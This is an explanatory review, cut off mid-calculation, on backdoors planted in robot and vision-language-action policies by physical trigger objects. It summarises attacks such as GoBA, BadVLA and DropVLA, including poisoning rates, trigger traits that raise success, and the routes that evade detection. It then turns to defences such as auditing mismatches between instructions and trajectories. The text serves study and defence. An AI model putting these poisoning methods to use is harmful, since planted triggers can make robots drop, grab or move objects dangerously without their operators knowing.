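# Detecting backdoors triggered by physical objects in the training data of robots and other embodied AI

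## What is a physical-object backdoor, and how does it enter robot training data?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers built the first backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers. Over the past two years they have also built them into robot policies, the functions that map what a robot observes to what it does. The trigger in a robot policy is often a real object in the scene, such as a mug or a box. This is called a physical trigger, whereas a digital trigger is a pattern edited into the camera image.

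Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a physical-object backdoor called GoBA, described in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. Their policy controls a simulated arm at a table. When told to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket, it does so about as reliably as a policy trained on untouched data. But when a box with a toxic-material warning label is on the table, the policy responds to the same instruction by picking up the box and putting it down on the right-hand side of the table. This happens without anyone tampering with the camera feed or the software. The researchers had mixed recordings of an arm moving that box into the training data, about a tenth of the total, and the policy learned from them in the same way as from the rest of the data.

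Planted behaviours vary widely. *TMT* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors while a robot runs, shows three attacks on a task in which the arm should put two food items in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm wanders away from the objects. Under GoBA, it carries off the box. Under DropVLA, it approaches the right object and then the gripper opens. This last kind of behaviour looks like ordinary clumsiness, and it also occurs on real hardware. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), a common workshop object in view made an arm drop a screw while lifting it.

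### What counts as a backdoor, and as success

Adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning. Much of it is crude. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes "availability" poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything and which ordinary performance metrics usually reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because the attacker wants two things at once. Zhou and colleagues write them as two conditions on the backdoored model $f'$:

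$$\Pr[f'(x)\neq y]\le\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[f'(x\oplus\tau)=y_{\text{adv}}]\ge\gamma$$

Here $x$ is a clean input, $y$ is its correct output, $x\oplus\tau$ is the same input with the trigger $\tau$ in it, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the output the attacker wants. The attacker will tolerate an error rate of at most $\sigma$ on clean inputs and requires the planted behaviour to occur at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

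The first condition concerns clean performance, which is how well the model works when no trigger is present, and it explains why normal acceptance tests miss backdoors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the study that introduced backdoors in neural networks, describes a hypothetical customer who accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data. The held-out data contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes. Poisoning may not lower clean performance at all. One of the poisoned GoBA policies completed 92.9% of its clean trials on a set of tasks where its unpoisoned counterpart completed 88.4%.

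The second condition gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs. For a classifier this is easy to count: either the triggered image gets the attacker's label or it does not. Robot studies disagree about what to count. Zhou and colleagues sort triggered trials into three levels: the arm touches nothing, it touches the planted target without finishing the job, or it completes the planted goal. *BadVLA* (2025), by contrast, uses

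$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\left(1-\frac{SR_w}{\widehat{SR}_w}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

where $SR_w$ and $SR_{w/o}$ are the backdoored policy's rates of success at the original task with and without the trigger, and the hats mark the same rates for an unpoisoned policy. By this measure an arm that merely freezes whenever the trigger appears scores 100%, provided it works normally otherwise. The choice matters a lot. For one and the same GoBA model, the original task failed in 98.9% of triggered trials on average, while the arm completed the planted goal in only 58.4%. Anyone comparing headline figures across papers has to check which event each of them counts.

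Papers also define the poisoning rate differently. In GoBA it is $M/(N+M)$, with $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean demonstrations, so a 10% rate for a task with 50 clean demonstrations means five or six poisoned ones. Other papers count single camera frames. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of the frames in which a simulated driver pressed the accelerator, or 2.31% of the whole dataset.

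### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Most of the policies in these studies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recordings of someone doing the task. Each recorded run is called a demonstration, or episode. A person steers the arm by remote control, and at each time step the system stores the camera images, the state of the joints and gripper, and the person's command. Each run usually has one written instruction.

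Training works through these time steps. The network receives the images, the robot's state and the instruction, and predicts a command. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded command becomes more probable. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that training minimises. Written out as an average over $n$ demonstrations, it is

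$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\big(a_{i,t}\;\big|\;h_{i,t},\,c_i\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of time steps in demonstration $i$, $c_i$ is its instruction, $a_{i,t}$ is the recorded action at step $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to then. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to the recorded action.

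Nothing in this formula refers to the soup or the basket, and the policy earns no reward for finishing the task. It only has to match the recorded commands. If a few demonstrations show a box on the table and an arm going for the box, the policy can match all of the recordings by going for the box when there is one and for the soup when there isn't. The training procedure is working as designed when it produces this behavior. Gu and colleagues made the same point about classifiers, writing that giving special treatment to inputs with some property is "within the intended use case of a neural network". They therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if other kinds of attack were solved.

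Errors also compound in behaviour cloning, because a small error puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next prediction is worse. A planted behaviour can therefore do damage even if it is brief. Kalra and colleagues showed this in a simple car-racing game, where they allowed the trigger to appear in only 100 frames. The mean score fell from 833 to 795 when the trigger appeared at random times, and to about −4,700 when it appeared at critical moments.

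### Vision-language-action models

Several of the attacked policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a vision-language model, already trained on internet images and text, that is trained further on robot demonstrations to output actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the one that attack studies use most. This 7-billion-parameter model takes a camera image and an instruction and returns seven numbers, usually three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and treats the bins as words in the language model's vocabulary, so it chooses an action by predicting the next few words. Other VLAs, such as π0, produce continuous values directly, often as a "chunk" of several future actions that the arm carries out before the policy processes a new camera image.

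Most backdoor defences come from image classification, where the output is one label from a short list. They are harder to apply to robot actions, partly because there are so many possible outputs. Even with OpenVLA's bins, there are $256^7$ possible actions at each step, about $7\times10^{16}$, and a task can run for hundreds of steps. There is also no single correct trajectory, since the arm can take many paths to put the soup in the basket. Zhou and colleagues concede that a VLA dataset has no ground-truth trajectory in the traditional sense, and they treat the original recordings as correct by convention. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" in a poisoned classification set is plainly mislabelled, but a poisoned demonstration can be a smooth, competent movement, physically sensible at every step, that is wrong because it carries out a different instruction from the one given.

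### LIBERO, the usual test bed

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which was built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, not security. It has 130 manipulation tasks. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are, which object to move, or what to do with it. A fourth suite of 100 tasks mixes these, but attack studies usually use only its ten long tasks. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse.

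LIBERO defines success as a list of conditions, such as a given object being in the basket, and the simulator checks them automatically. Researchers can therefore run hundreds of trials with and without a trigger with little effort, which is probably a large part of why they use the suite. However, LIBERO results come from tidy simulated scenes. Tests on real arms are smaller. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which uses an extra blue cup as the trigger, reports 20 triggered trials on each of four tasks.

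### Three ways in

A backdoor can enter through contributed data, an outsourced training run, or a downloaded model. The route largely determines what evidence the defender will have.

GoBA assumes the first route, in which the attacker can add a small number of demonstrations to a dataset but has no access to the model or the training run. The attacker could be an organisation that publishes a dataset online or one person on a data-collection team. Robot learning is exposed to this attack because it pools recordings from many laboratories. The collection that OpenVLA's training data comes from combines more than 70 datasets. The defender has the poisoned files, which in GoBA contain two clues: the recurring box and arm movements that don't match the instruction. Signs of image editing are unlikely when an operator has put a real object on the table and recorded the scene.

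In clean-label poisoning, the recorded action remains correct for the example. This removes the more obvious clue, a wrong action, and leaves the trigger as the main thing to find. Kalra and colleagues added a small red patch only to frames in which the driver was already accelerating, so each frame still showed a sensible decision.

*BadVLA* assumes that training is outsourced. A customer without enough computing power sends a job to a training service, and the service is the attacker. The service can add examples or change the training objective, and Gu and colleagues noted that a malicious trainer could even set the weights by hand. The customer's copy of the data stays clean throughout. *BadVLA* also reported that data poisoning alone failed on the same models, but the failed baseline paired the trigger with random actions. This failure is not a general rule, since GoBA succeeded a few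 months later by only adding demonstrations.

The third route is a finished model from a public repository. Few robotics groups train a VLA from scratch; most download weights and fine-tune them, or continue training them on a smaller dataset of their own. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of American traffic signs and retrained part of the network on Swedish signs. The new classifier was right on 74.9% of clean images and on 61.6% of images with the trigger. A defender who downloads a model may never have seen the data that introduced the backdoor. Open publication helps only partly. The training data and code of *OpenVLA* are public, but it is built on three earlier open-weight models (SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2) whose training data are not public.

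Of the three routes, only contributed data reliably leaves traces in the recordings that the defender trains on. Methods that examine training examples can't find the backdoor when the poison was in someone else's copy of the data, or when no data was poisoned.

### Physical triggers, digital triggers and adversarial patches

To use a digital trigger, an attacker must change pixels somewhere between the camera and the policy. A physical trigger only requires someone to put an object in view, and a common object may appear there with no attacker present. *BadVLA* tested both kinds, using a block of pixels as the digital trigger and a red mug and a red stick as physical triggers.

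A pixel pattern can be identical in every poisoned frame, but a physical object's appearance changes with distance, angle, lighting and whatever stands in front of it. *BEAT*, a study of household agents that plan with vision-language models, identifies this variation as the reason object triggers are hard to implant. The variation also complicates detection, because the defender has no fixed pattern to search for. Some backdoors, such as the one in *AttackVLA* (2025), combine a physical object with a particular phrase in the instruction.

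Physical triggers differ from adversarial patches, though the two are easy to confuse. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented printed stickers that make an image classifier ignore the rest of a scene and report a class the attacker chose. Nobody had tampered with the classifier's training. The attacker computes the sticker's pattern from the behaviour of trained networks to exploit their existing weaknesses, and the pattern tends to be colourful and conspicuous. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the object first and training makes the model respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary object that attracts no attention. This difference matters for detection because an input pattern that makes a policy fail does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the training.

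### From stop signs to robots

Physical triggers date from the earliest backdoor research. Gu and colleagues (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored classifier called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a pair of reading glasses to trigger a backdoor in a face-recognition system, which then recognised different people wearing them as one chosen person. With one type of trigger, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, which is close to the position of someone who contributes robot demonstrations today.

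All of these are researchers' demonstrations. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists involve a chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no robots.

### Where a defender can look

The first place to look for a backdoor is the training data. A defender who has the training set can inspect the recordings and check where they came from. The defender can also run the examples through a trained network and compare their representations, the vectors of internal values that the network computes for each input. The representations of poisoned examples may differ from those of clean ones.

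The second is the trained model. Trigger reconstruction, for example, uses optimisation to search for an input change that activates a suspected backdoor. It does not require the poisoned data, so someone who downloaded a checkpoint or paid for a training run can still use it.

The last place to look for a backdoor is the running robot, where a monitor checks observations, internal values or movements for signs that one has activated. This can work however the backdoor got in, but by the time the monitor detects it, the trigger object is already in view and the arm may be moving.

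NIST cautions that most existing defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. A box used as a trigger has no fixed pattern in the training images because the camera sees it from a different angle in each recording, and a robot's policy outputs arm movements rather than image labels.

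## How well do physical triggers work, and how few poisoned demonstrations do they need?

Physical triggers work well in simulation. When about a tenth of the demonstrations are poisoned, the trigger object makes the robot fail its original task in nearly every trial. On real robot arms, published attack success rates range from 20% to 100%, mostly from small samples. Much of this spread comes from differences in the attacker's goal. Very little poisoned data is needed to make a policy fail or perform one simple wrong action, but getting it to complete a different task takes more poisoned data or control over the training.

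### Seven objects on ten faces

The first large test of physical triggers used face recognition. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, of which 2,670 showed a trigger. For each object, they labelled some of the photographs showing it as one chosen person, mixed them with clean photographs, and trained three standard networks. They repeated this with each of the ten volunteers as the chosen person and averaged the results.

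When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven objects made the networks name the chosen person in more than 90% of new trigger photographs, except that white tape reached only 81% on a network called DenseNet. On two of the three networks, several triggers lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 94%, which a careful acceptance test might detect. The paper calls the effect on clean performance negligible, but this was true only of the third network.

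Earrings worked much less well, succeeding in 58% to 85% of cases, depending on the network, and reducing DenseNet's accuracy on clean photographs to 63%. Their size probably wasn't the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. The researchers suspected their position. Maps of the image regions that drove the networks' decisions highlighted the middle of the face, even in photographs with earrings. To test the effect of position, the researchers digitally moved the objects. Earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time, while moving objects off the face lowered the success rate from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for a bandana. Ordinary objects therefore worked better as triggers when they were in a part of the image the network already used.

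Few contributors to a robot dataset could poison a quarter of it. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who supplied the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and put a trigger in a quarter of those photographs. Four trigger objects still worked at least 97% of the time, while dot stickers worked 85% of the time and tape 68%. The study also found that four leading defences did poorly against these backdoors.

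### A box on the table

To carry out an attacker's task, a backdoored robot arm has to keep making wrong decisions, often for hundreds of steps, whereas a backdoored face-recognition network has to make only one. Each of the robot's decisions also changes what its camera sees next. It was therefore not obvious that a few poisoned demonstrations could teach a robot the whole task.

GoBA, the attack with the toxic-material box, showed that physical triggers can work. Zhou and colleagues added object-triggered demonstrations to LIBERO at a 10% poisoning rate and trained two VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA. They scored the results on three levels. At level 1 the arm touches no object, at level 2 it touches the planted target but doesn't complete the planted task, and at level 3 it completes the task.

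Averaged over the four task suites, π0 reached level 3 in 97.0% of triggered trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%. OpenVLA reached level 2 in another 33% to 41% of trials, depending on the suite, so its gripper moved toward the box in well over 90% of trials. This suggests that OpenVLA doesn't resist the attack better than π0. It responded to the trigger almost as reliably but was worse at handling the box. OpenVLA also performs worse than π0 on its intended tasks.

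A test with different trigger objects supports the same conclusion. When the object was a knife, which the human operators had found the hardest to grasp, level 3 fell to 25.6% and level 2 rose to 59.0%. A low completion rate of this kind is little reassurance to a defender, because an arm that repeatedly fumbles with a knife nobody asked it to pick up is still dangerous.

Colour made a noticeable difference. With a packet of cookies as the trigger, OpenVLA completed the planted task in 62.3% of trials when the packet had its original wrapper and in 77.3% when the wrapper was plain white. Black and random-noise wrappers fell in between. Size hardly mattered. The completion rate stayed between 48% and 55% as the researchers varied the packet from a tenth of its normal width (a thousandth of its volume) to more than three times its normal volume. The planted task in these runs was to put the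 instructed object in the wrong place, so the difficulty of gripping a tiny packet would not have lowered the rate.

The size result means that checking only the prominent objects in a scene could miss a trigger. It doesn't show that a backdoored policy responds to its trigger at any size, because in each of these tests the packet was the same size during training and testing.

### From a tenth of the data to one demonstration

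Zhou and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate. The policy completed the planted task in 84.9% of triggered trials at a 10% poisoning rate, 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%. At 2%, each task had one poisoned demonstration alongside its 50 clean ones, and the original task still failed in 99.6% of triggered trials. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and the attack worked only on those, which partly explains the steep drop from 2%. For a dataset with many tasks, the number of poisoned demonstrations per task may be more useful to a defender than the overall percentage.

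*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports much higher success with 1% of demonstrations poisoned. In one set of experiments, the researchers replaced five of 500 demonstrations, none of them from the same task. The resulting policy completed the planted task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger and the original task in 95.2% of trials without it. Across four VLAs and four LIBERO suites, the policies completed the planted task 78.2% of the time on average.

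These figures are for a stronger attacker than GoBA's. This attacker has full access to the model, adjusts the trigger object to suit it, and runs the training. An outsider who slips five recordings into a shared dataset can do only part of this. The researchers also reran GoBA's method at 1%, and its success rate averaged between 7.7% and 17.2%, depending on the model. That range is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve with an ordinary object, although the team that did the rerun was presenting a rival attack. The trigger's appearance accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers kept their special training procedure but used the unadjusted object, success fell from 86.4% to 20.4%. With the adjusted object and a plainer training procedure, it was 68.8%.

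Even in the weak rerun of GoBA, the original task failed in 73% to 94% of triggered trials, depending on the model. Some of those failures would have happened without the backdoor, since unpoisoned OpenVLA failed in 32% of trials with the trigger object present. The other three models, when unpoisoned, failed in less than 10% of such trials, so the backdoor caused most of their failures.

The researchers also recorded how far the arm got in each trial: approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement. Under every attack, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object. With GoBA on one model, about half the trials failed between lift and release. This matches the OpenVLA results at 10%. A few demonstrations are enough to send the arm to the wrong object, but it is harder for the attacker to make the arm handle that object as intended.

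Raising the poisoning rate does not always make an attack more successful. *AttackVLA* tested an attack that combines an object with a phrase in the instruction, and success on OpenVLA averaged 61% at a 2% poisoning rate, 75% at 4% and 76% at 10%. On π0-fast, a variant of π0, the averages were 28%, 43% and 41%. The effect also varied by task suite. Between the 2% and 10% rates, success on the long tasks rose from 8% to 49% with OpenVLA but did not rise with π0-fast. The largest gain for π0-fast over that range, from 21% to 81%, was on the suite that varies the object to be moved.

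Short planted behaviours need very few poisoned demonstrations. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a single action, opening the gripper while the arm is holding something. They poisoned 0.31% of 432 demonstrations, or about one. The gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance in 98.67% of simulated trials, and the policy kept about 99% of its clean performance. The trigger was a red dot edited into a corner of the image, so the result is not evidence that one recording of a real object would work as well. Still, a defender can't dismiss a single suspicious demonstration as too rare to matter.

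BadVLA's attacker has the easiest goal, because the backdoor only has to make the model fail its task. The attacker also controls the training. When *AttackVLA* retested BadVLA with a red mug as the trigger, the original task failed in about 98% of trials on each of three VLAs. *AttackVLA* acknowledges that this failure rate cannot separate failures caused by the backdoor from those that would have happened anyway.

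### Tests on real arms

Real hardware adds camera noise, imprecise motion and changing light. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, a preliminary workshop paper, tested two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. Each had to sort screws by colour and pack workshop items. The policies were small visuomotor networks, which map camera images to movements without a large language model. The researchers altered five demonstrations and used objects commonly found in such workspaces as triggers.

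| Task and arm | Clean trials completed | Triggered trials with the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting, FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Colour sorting, xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Packing, FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Packing, xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The five poisoned demonstrations made up 10% of the data. The planted mistake was also brief, dropping an item while lifting it. An arm can drop things by accident too, but at most three of the 40 clean trials could have been accidental drops, so accidents can't explain most of the 36 drops in the triggered trials.

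*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tested a more demanding backdoor on a real arm, an AgileX PiPER running a VLA called π0.5. When a blue cup was in view, the backdoor was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction, pick up the cup and set it on a white plate. Each task had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The arm completed the planted task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), with rates ranging from 40% to 70% across tasks. It failed the original task in 72 of the 80 trials, but many of the failures on the hardest task would have occurred without a backdoor, since a policy trained only on clean data succeeded there in just 35% of its trials.

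*AttackVLA* tested π0-fast policies on a Franka arm, with 4% of the training demonstrations poisoned. A blue cube together with a phrase in the instruction made the arm complete a planted task in 50% of 200 trials. The same policies completed their ordinary tasks in only 60% of clean trials. The 50% can't be credited to the cube alone, since in the paper's simulations a phrase without an object worked better on average (67%) than an object without a phrase (46%).

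In Xu and colleagues' other Franka test, a blue cube alone made the gripper open in 20% of 200 trials. *AttackVLA* reports the same success rate over the same number of trials for TabVLA, an earlier name for DropVLA. The two papers share several authors and probably describe the same experiment.

The Franka results contradict the pattern in simulation, where opening the gripper was the easiest behaviour to plant. The likely reason is the trigger's position in the image.

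### Poisoned data in which every action is correct

In every robot-arm attack above that adds or alters demonstrations, the poisoned demonstrations show the arm doing something wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this, and Kalra and colleagues measured how much data it needs in behaviour cloning.

In their racing game, the red patch appeared only in accelerating frames. With 2.31% of the dataset poisoned, the trained policies accelerated 96.5% of the time when shown the patch, compared with 30.8% for policies trained without it. A less conspicuous patch of random noise reached 80.4% at the same poisoning rate. Ordinary driving scores barely changed until 70% to 80% of the accelerating frames carried the patch, so a team that tested only clean driving would have had no warning at lower levels of poisoning.

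Clean-label poisoning limits the attacker to actions that the demonstrators take anyway. This matters little in driving, where an ordinary action such as accelerating can cause a crash at the wrong moment. It may matter more for robot arms, where the attacker may want the robot to perform a whole task that no clean demonstration contains. The evidence is also only indirect for a physical trigger on an arm, because the patch was digital and always in the same corner, and the policy chose among only five actions. Kalra and colleagues raised the possibility of using physical objects but did not test it.

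### Driving models and household agents

Object triggers have also worked in models that make high-level decisions for a vehicle or robot. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used an attack called BadVLMDriver to plant backdoors in two vision-language models of the kind that developers propose as advisers for self-driving cars. Such a model processes images of a street scene and recommends an action in words, which a separate system turns into steering and braking.

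The researchers collected 100 photographs of people holding balloons, taking some themselves and finding others online. The backdoored model, whose trigger was a red balloon, recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of them. The researchers also edited five kinds of object into 1,000 street images, where the attack's success rate ranged from 57% to 90%, depending on the object, the model and the planted advice. The backdoor tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles.

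Ni and colleagues also report how often the planted advice appeared with no trigger, which few of the robot studies do. It appeared in 0% to 3.7% of ordinary street images. The higher end would be risky for an attacker, since testers would probably notice a model that recommends unnecessary sudden braking in one scene out of 27. The 92% refers only to written answers, since nobody drove a car. The attacker also supplies the whole model and trains it on equal numbers of triggered and clean examples, so the result is little evidence of how small a share of poisoned data would be enough.

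In *BEAT*, objects in the home triggered household agents to carry out a planted multi-step plan in up to 80% of cases. This attacker also controls the training. When poisoned data were scarce, BEAT's training method improved activation accuracy by up to 39% over ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker who could only contribute data would presumably do worse.

### The results side by side

The success rates below count different events, and a higher number does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

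| Study | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Setting | What counts as success | Success rate | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Six objects worn on the face | 25% of images | Real photographs | Network names the chosen person | 81–100% | 10 trained models per object and network |
| Zhou and colleagues | Box with a warning label | 10% of demonstrations | Simulated arm | Arm completes the planted task | 97.0% (π0), 58.4% (OpenVLA) | Three rounds of testing per suite |
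| GoBA's method, rerun in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Cup, bottle or other object | 1% of demonstrations | Simulated arm | Arm completes the planted task | 7.7–17.2%, by model | 500 per model and suite |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Similar objects, adjusted to the model | 1%; attacker controls training | Simulated arm | Arm completes the planted task | 75.3–80.3%, by model | 500 per model and suite |
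| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Blue cup | About 1%; attacker controls training | Real arm | Arm completes the planted task | 57.5% | 80 |
| *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* | Common workshop objects | 10% (five demonstrations) | Two real arms | Arm makes the planted mistake | 80–100%, by arm and task | 40 |
| *AttackVLA* | Blue cube plus a phrase | 4% of demonstrations | Real arm | Arm completes the planted task | 50% | 200 |
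| Xu and colleagues | Red dot edited into the image | 0.31% of demonstrations | Simulated arm | Gripper opens within 0.05 seconds | 98.7% | 200 for each of three trained models |
| Xu and colleagues | Blue cube | 4% of demonstrations | Real arm | Gripper opens | 20% | 200 |
| Kalra and colleagues | 3×3-pixel patch | 2.31% of frames | Simulated car | Policy accelerates | 96.5% | 10 trained policies |
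| Ni and colleagues | Red balloon | Attacker supplies the model | Real photographs | Written answer recommends sudden acceleration | 92% | 100 photographs |

### What limits these attacks

The trigger's position is the best-documented limit. In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained with a red dot in the top-left corner of the image, where the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. Success fell to 0.5% when they moved the dot to the centre and to 85.5% when they moved it to the bottom-right corner. Changing the dot's shape, size or opacity made no difference. On the real arm, success fell to 20%. The researchers attribute much of this drop to the camera's changing viewpoint, which shifted the cube's place in the image even though the cube stayed still on the table.

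Backdoors can also depend on the trigger object's size and wrapper. When Zhou and colleagues tested policies with packets of a different size from the one in training, the backdoor failed in every combination but one. Policies trained on the original wrapper also responded to the noise-patterned one, and vice versa, but this did not happen with the plain colours. With three packets on the table instead of one, the arm completed the planted task in 27% of trials, down from 62%, although the original task still failed in 95.5% of the three-packet trials.

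A trigger that works only in certain positions or at certain sizes is less likely to be activated by accident, but someone testing the policy could also miss the backdoor by putting the right object in the wrong place or using one of the wrong size. Not all triggers are this sensitive to position. *BEAT* reports reliable activation in placements that its training data did not include.

The evidence from real robots is thin. The four tests above cover about 500 triggered trials, and 400 of those come from overlapping work by one group on one type of arm. If an arm makes the planted mistake in 9 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. For the 46 successes in 80 trials, it runs from about 47% to 68%. Even these intervals assume that the trials are independent and that future scenes will resemble the laboratory's. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*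 leaves open whether its backdoor would still work in new surroundings or with the objects arranged differently.

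## Can checking the recordings and their origin expose poisoned demonstrations?

Checking the recordings can sometimes expose poisoned demonstrations. It works best when the arm plainly does something other than what the instruction asks, as in GoBA. Software can already find mismatched instructions in robot datasets with high accuracy, and a simple calculation can then identify the object that the odd episodes share. However, the published tests used labelling errors rather than planted backdoors, and clean-label poisoning contains no mismatch to find. A defender can use records of origin to trace which policies a bad episode has affected, but not to determine whether a recording was poisoned.

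### When the motion contradicts the instruction

In a real-robot run from *TMT*, the instruction is to pick up a carrot and place it in a pot. An eggplant on the table is the trigger, and the arm instead grasps a knife and moves it toward the middle of the workspace. Anyone who knew the instruction and watched the recording would notice the mismatch. Few teams can watch tens of thousands of episodes that closely, so they need software to flag suspicious ones.

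In *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) built software to find demonstrations in which the robot's movements don't match the instruction. It doesn't need the final policy or a set of verified labels, but it assumes that most instructions in the dataset are right.

The method first converts each episode into three embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar episodes. A pretrained video model produces one embedding from the head camera and another from the wrist camera. A small network produces the third from the robot's joint states and actions. The researchers train this network on the dataset's own movements without showing it the instructions, so wrong instructions can't distort the embedding.

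The software then estimates the task separately from each of these data streams. It finds the 30 episodes with the closest embeddings and tallies their instructions, giving closer episodes more weight. It also computes the average embedding for every task and measures how far the episode lies from each average. It combines the two results with a geometric mean, so a task scores highly overall only if it scores highly on both.

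Some streams are more informative than others. The arm may block the wrist camera, or two tasks may need nearly the same joint movements. The method therefore gives stream $m$ of episode $i$ a reliability weight:

$$r_{i,m}=1-\frac{H\big(p_m(\cdot\mid i)\big)}{\log C}$$

Here $p_m(\cdot\mid i)$ is the stream's set of probabilities for the $C$ possible tasks, and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The weight is 1 if all the probability falls on one task and 0 if it is spread evenly. The final estimate for each task $y$ is a weighted combination of the streams:

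$$\log p(y\mid i)=\sum_m r_{i,m}\,\log p_m(y\mid i)+\text{constant}$$

If the most probable task differs from the recorded instruction, the software flags the episode and proposes the more probable task as a correction.

Holk and colleagues tested this by giving wrong instructions to 30% of the episodes in four LIBERO suites and in two real-robot datasets of 1,260 and 2,980 demonstrations. They measured F1, which combines the share of wrong instructions found with the share of flags that were correct. The method scored between 88.9% and 100% on the LIBERO suites, and 94.3% and 91.8% on the real-robot datasets. On LIBERO-Goal, it scored over 90%, while three rival methods scored between 52% and 72%. Removing the flagged episodes from LIBERO-Goal raised the trained policy's success rate from 58.7% to 77.5%.

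### Why planted episodes may be harder to flag

Holk and colleagues tested the method on swapped instructions, not deliberate backdoors, and the difference probably matters. When a researcher swaps an instruction, the objects, layout and motion still match the original task. In a GoBA-style episode, the objects and layout fit the instruction, and only the motion is wrong. If a dataset contains five such episodes, at least 26 of the 30 nearest neighbours of each one must be clean. If the embeddings mostly reflect the scene, those neighbours will largely carry the same instruction as the poisoned episode, and the software will find no conflict. LIBERO-Goal is the most relevant benchmark because its tasks share one scene and differ in what the arm does, so the result there is encouraging.

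The method also relies on a fixed list of tasks, each with several episodes, and can only propose corrections from that list. A planted task, such as moving a box with a warning label to the right, isn't on the list. An episode of this kind might instead get low reliability weights on every stream, which the software can report separately. Holk and colleagues intended that signal for faulty observations, and at the strictest threshold they tried, it caught 77.8% of the episodes in which the operator had neglected the head camera. Community datasets have no fixed list because contributors write instructions in their own words, and they leave that case to future work.

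Short planted behaviours are probably also hard to detect. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* built its poisoned demonstrations by changing one segment of the motion and keeping the rest of the episode. A screw dropped halfway through may barely change an embedding of the whole episode. The obvious thing to try is comparing demonstrations of the same task segment by segment.

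The method's advice to correct a wrong instruction rather than delete the episode suits ordinary labelling errors, but not suspected backdoors. For ordinary errors, policies on one set of real-robot tasks reached 90.0% success after correction and 78.8% after deletion, since the motion was still useful. With a suspected backdoor, correction would leave both the trigger and the planted motion in the training set, so it is safer to quarantine the episode.

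False alarms also matter more when poison is rare. Suppose five of 500 episodes are poisoned, the rate used in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, and the software flags all five along with 1% of the clean ones. The auditor then has ten episodes to examine, and half of them are clean.

### Finding the object that the odd episodes share

The ten flagged episodes can still reveal the trigger. Suppose an object detector lists everything visible in each of the 500 episodes, and a blue cup appears in exactly five, all of them among the ten. If the cup had nothing to do with the flags, its five episodes would be a random draw from the 500. The probability that all five would land among the ten is

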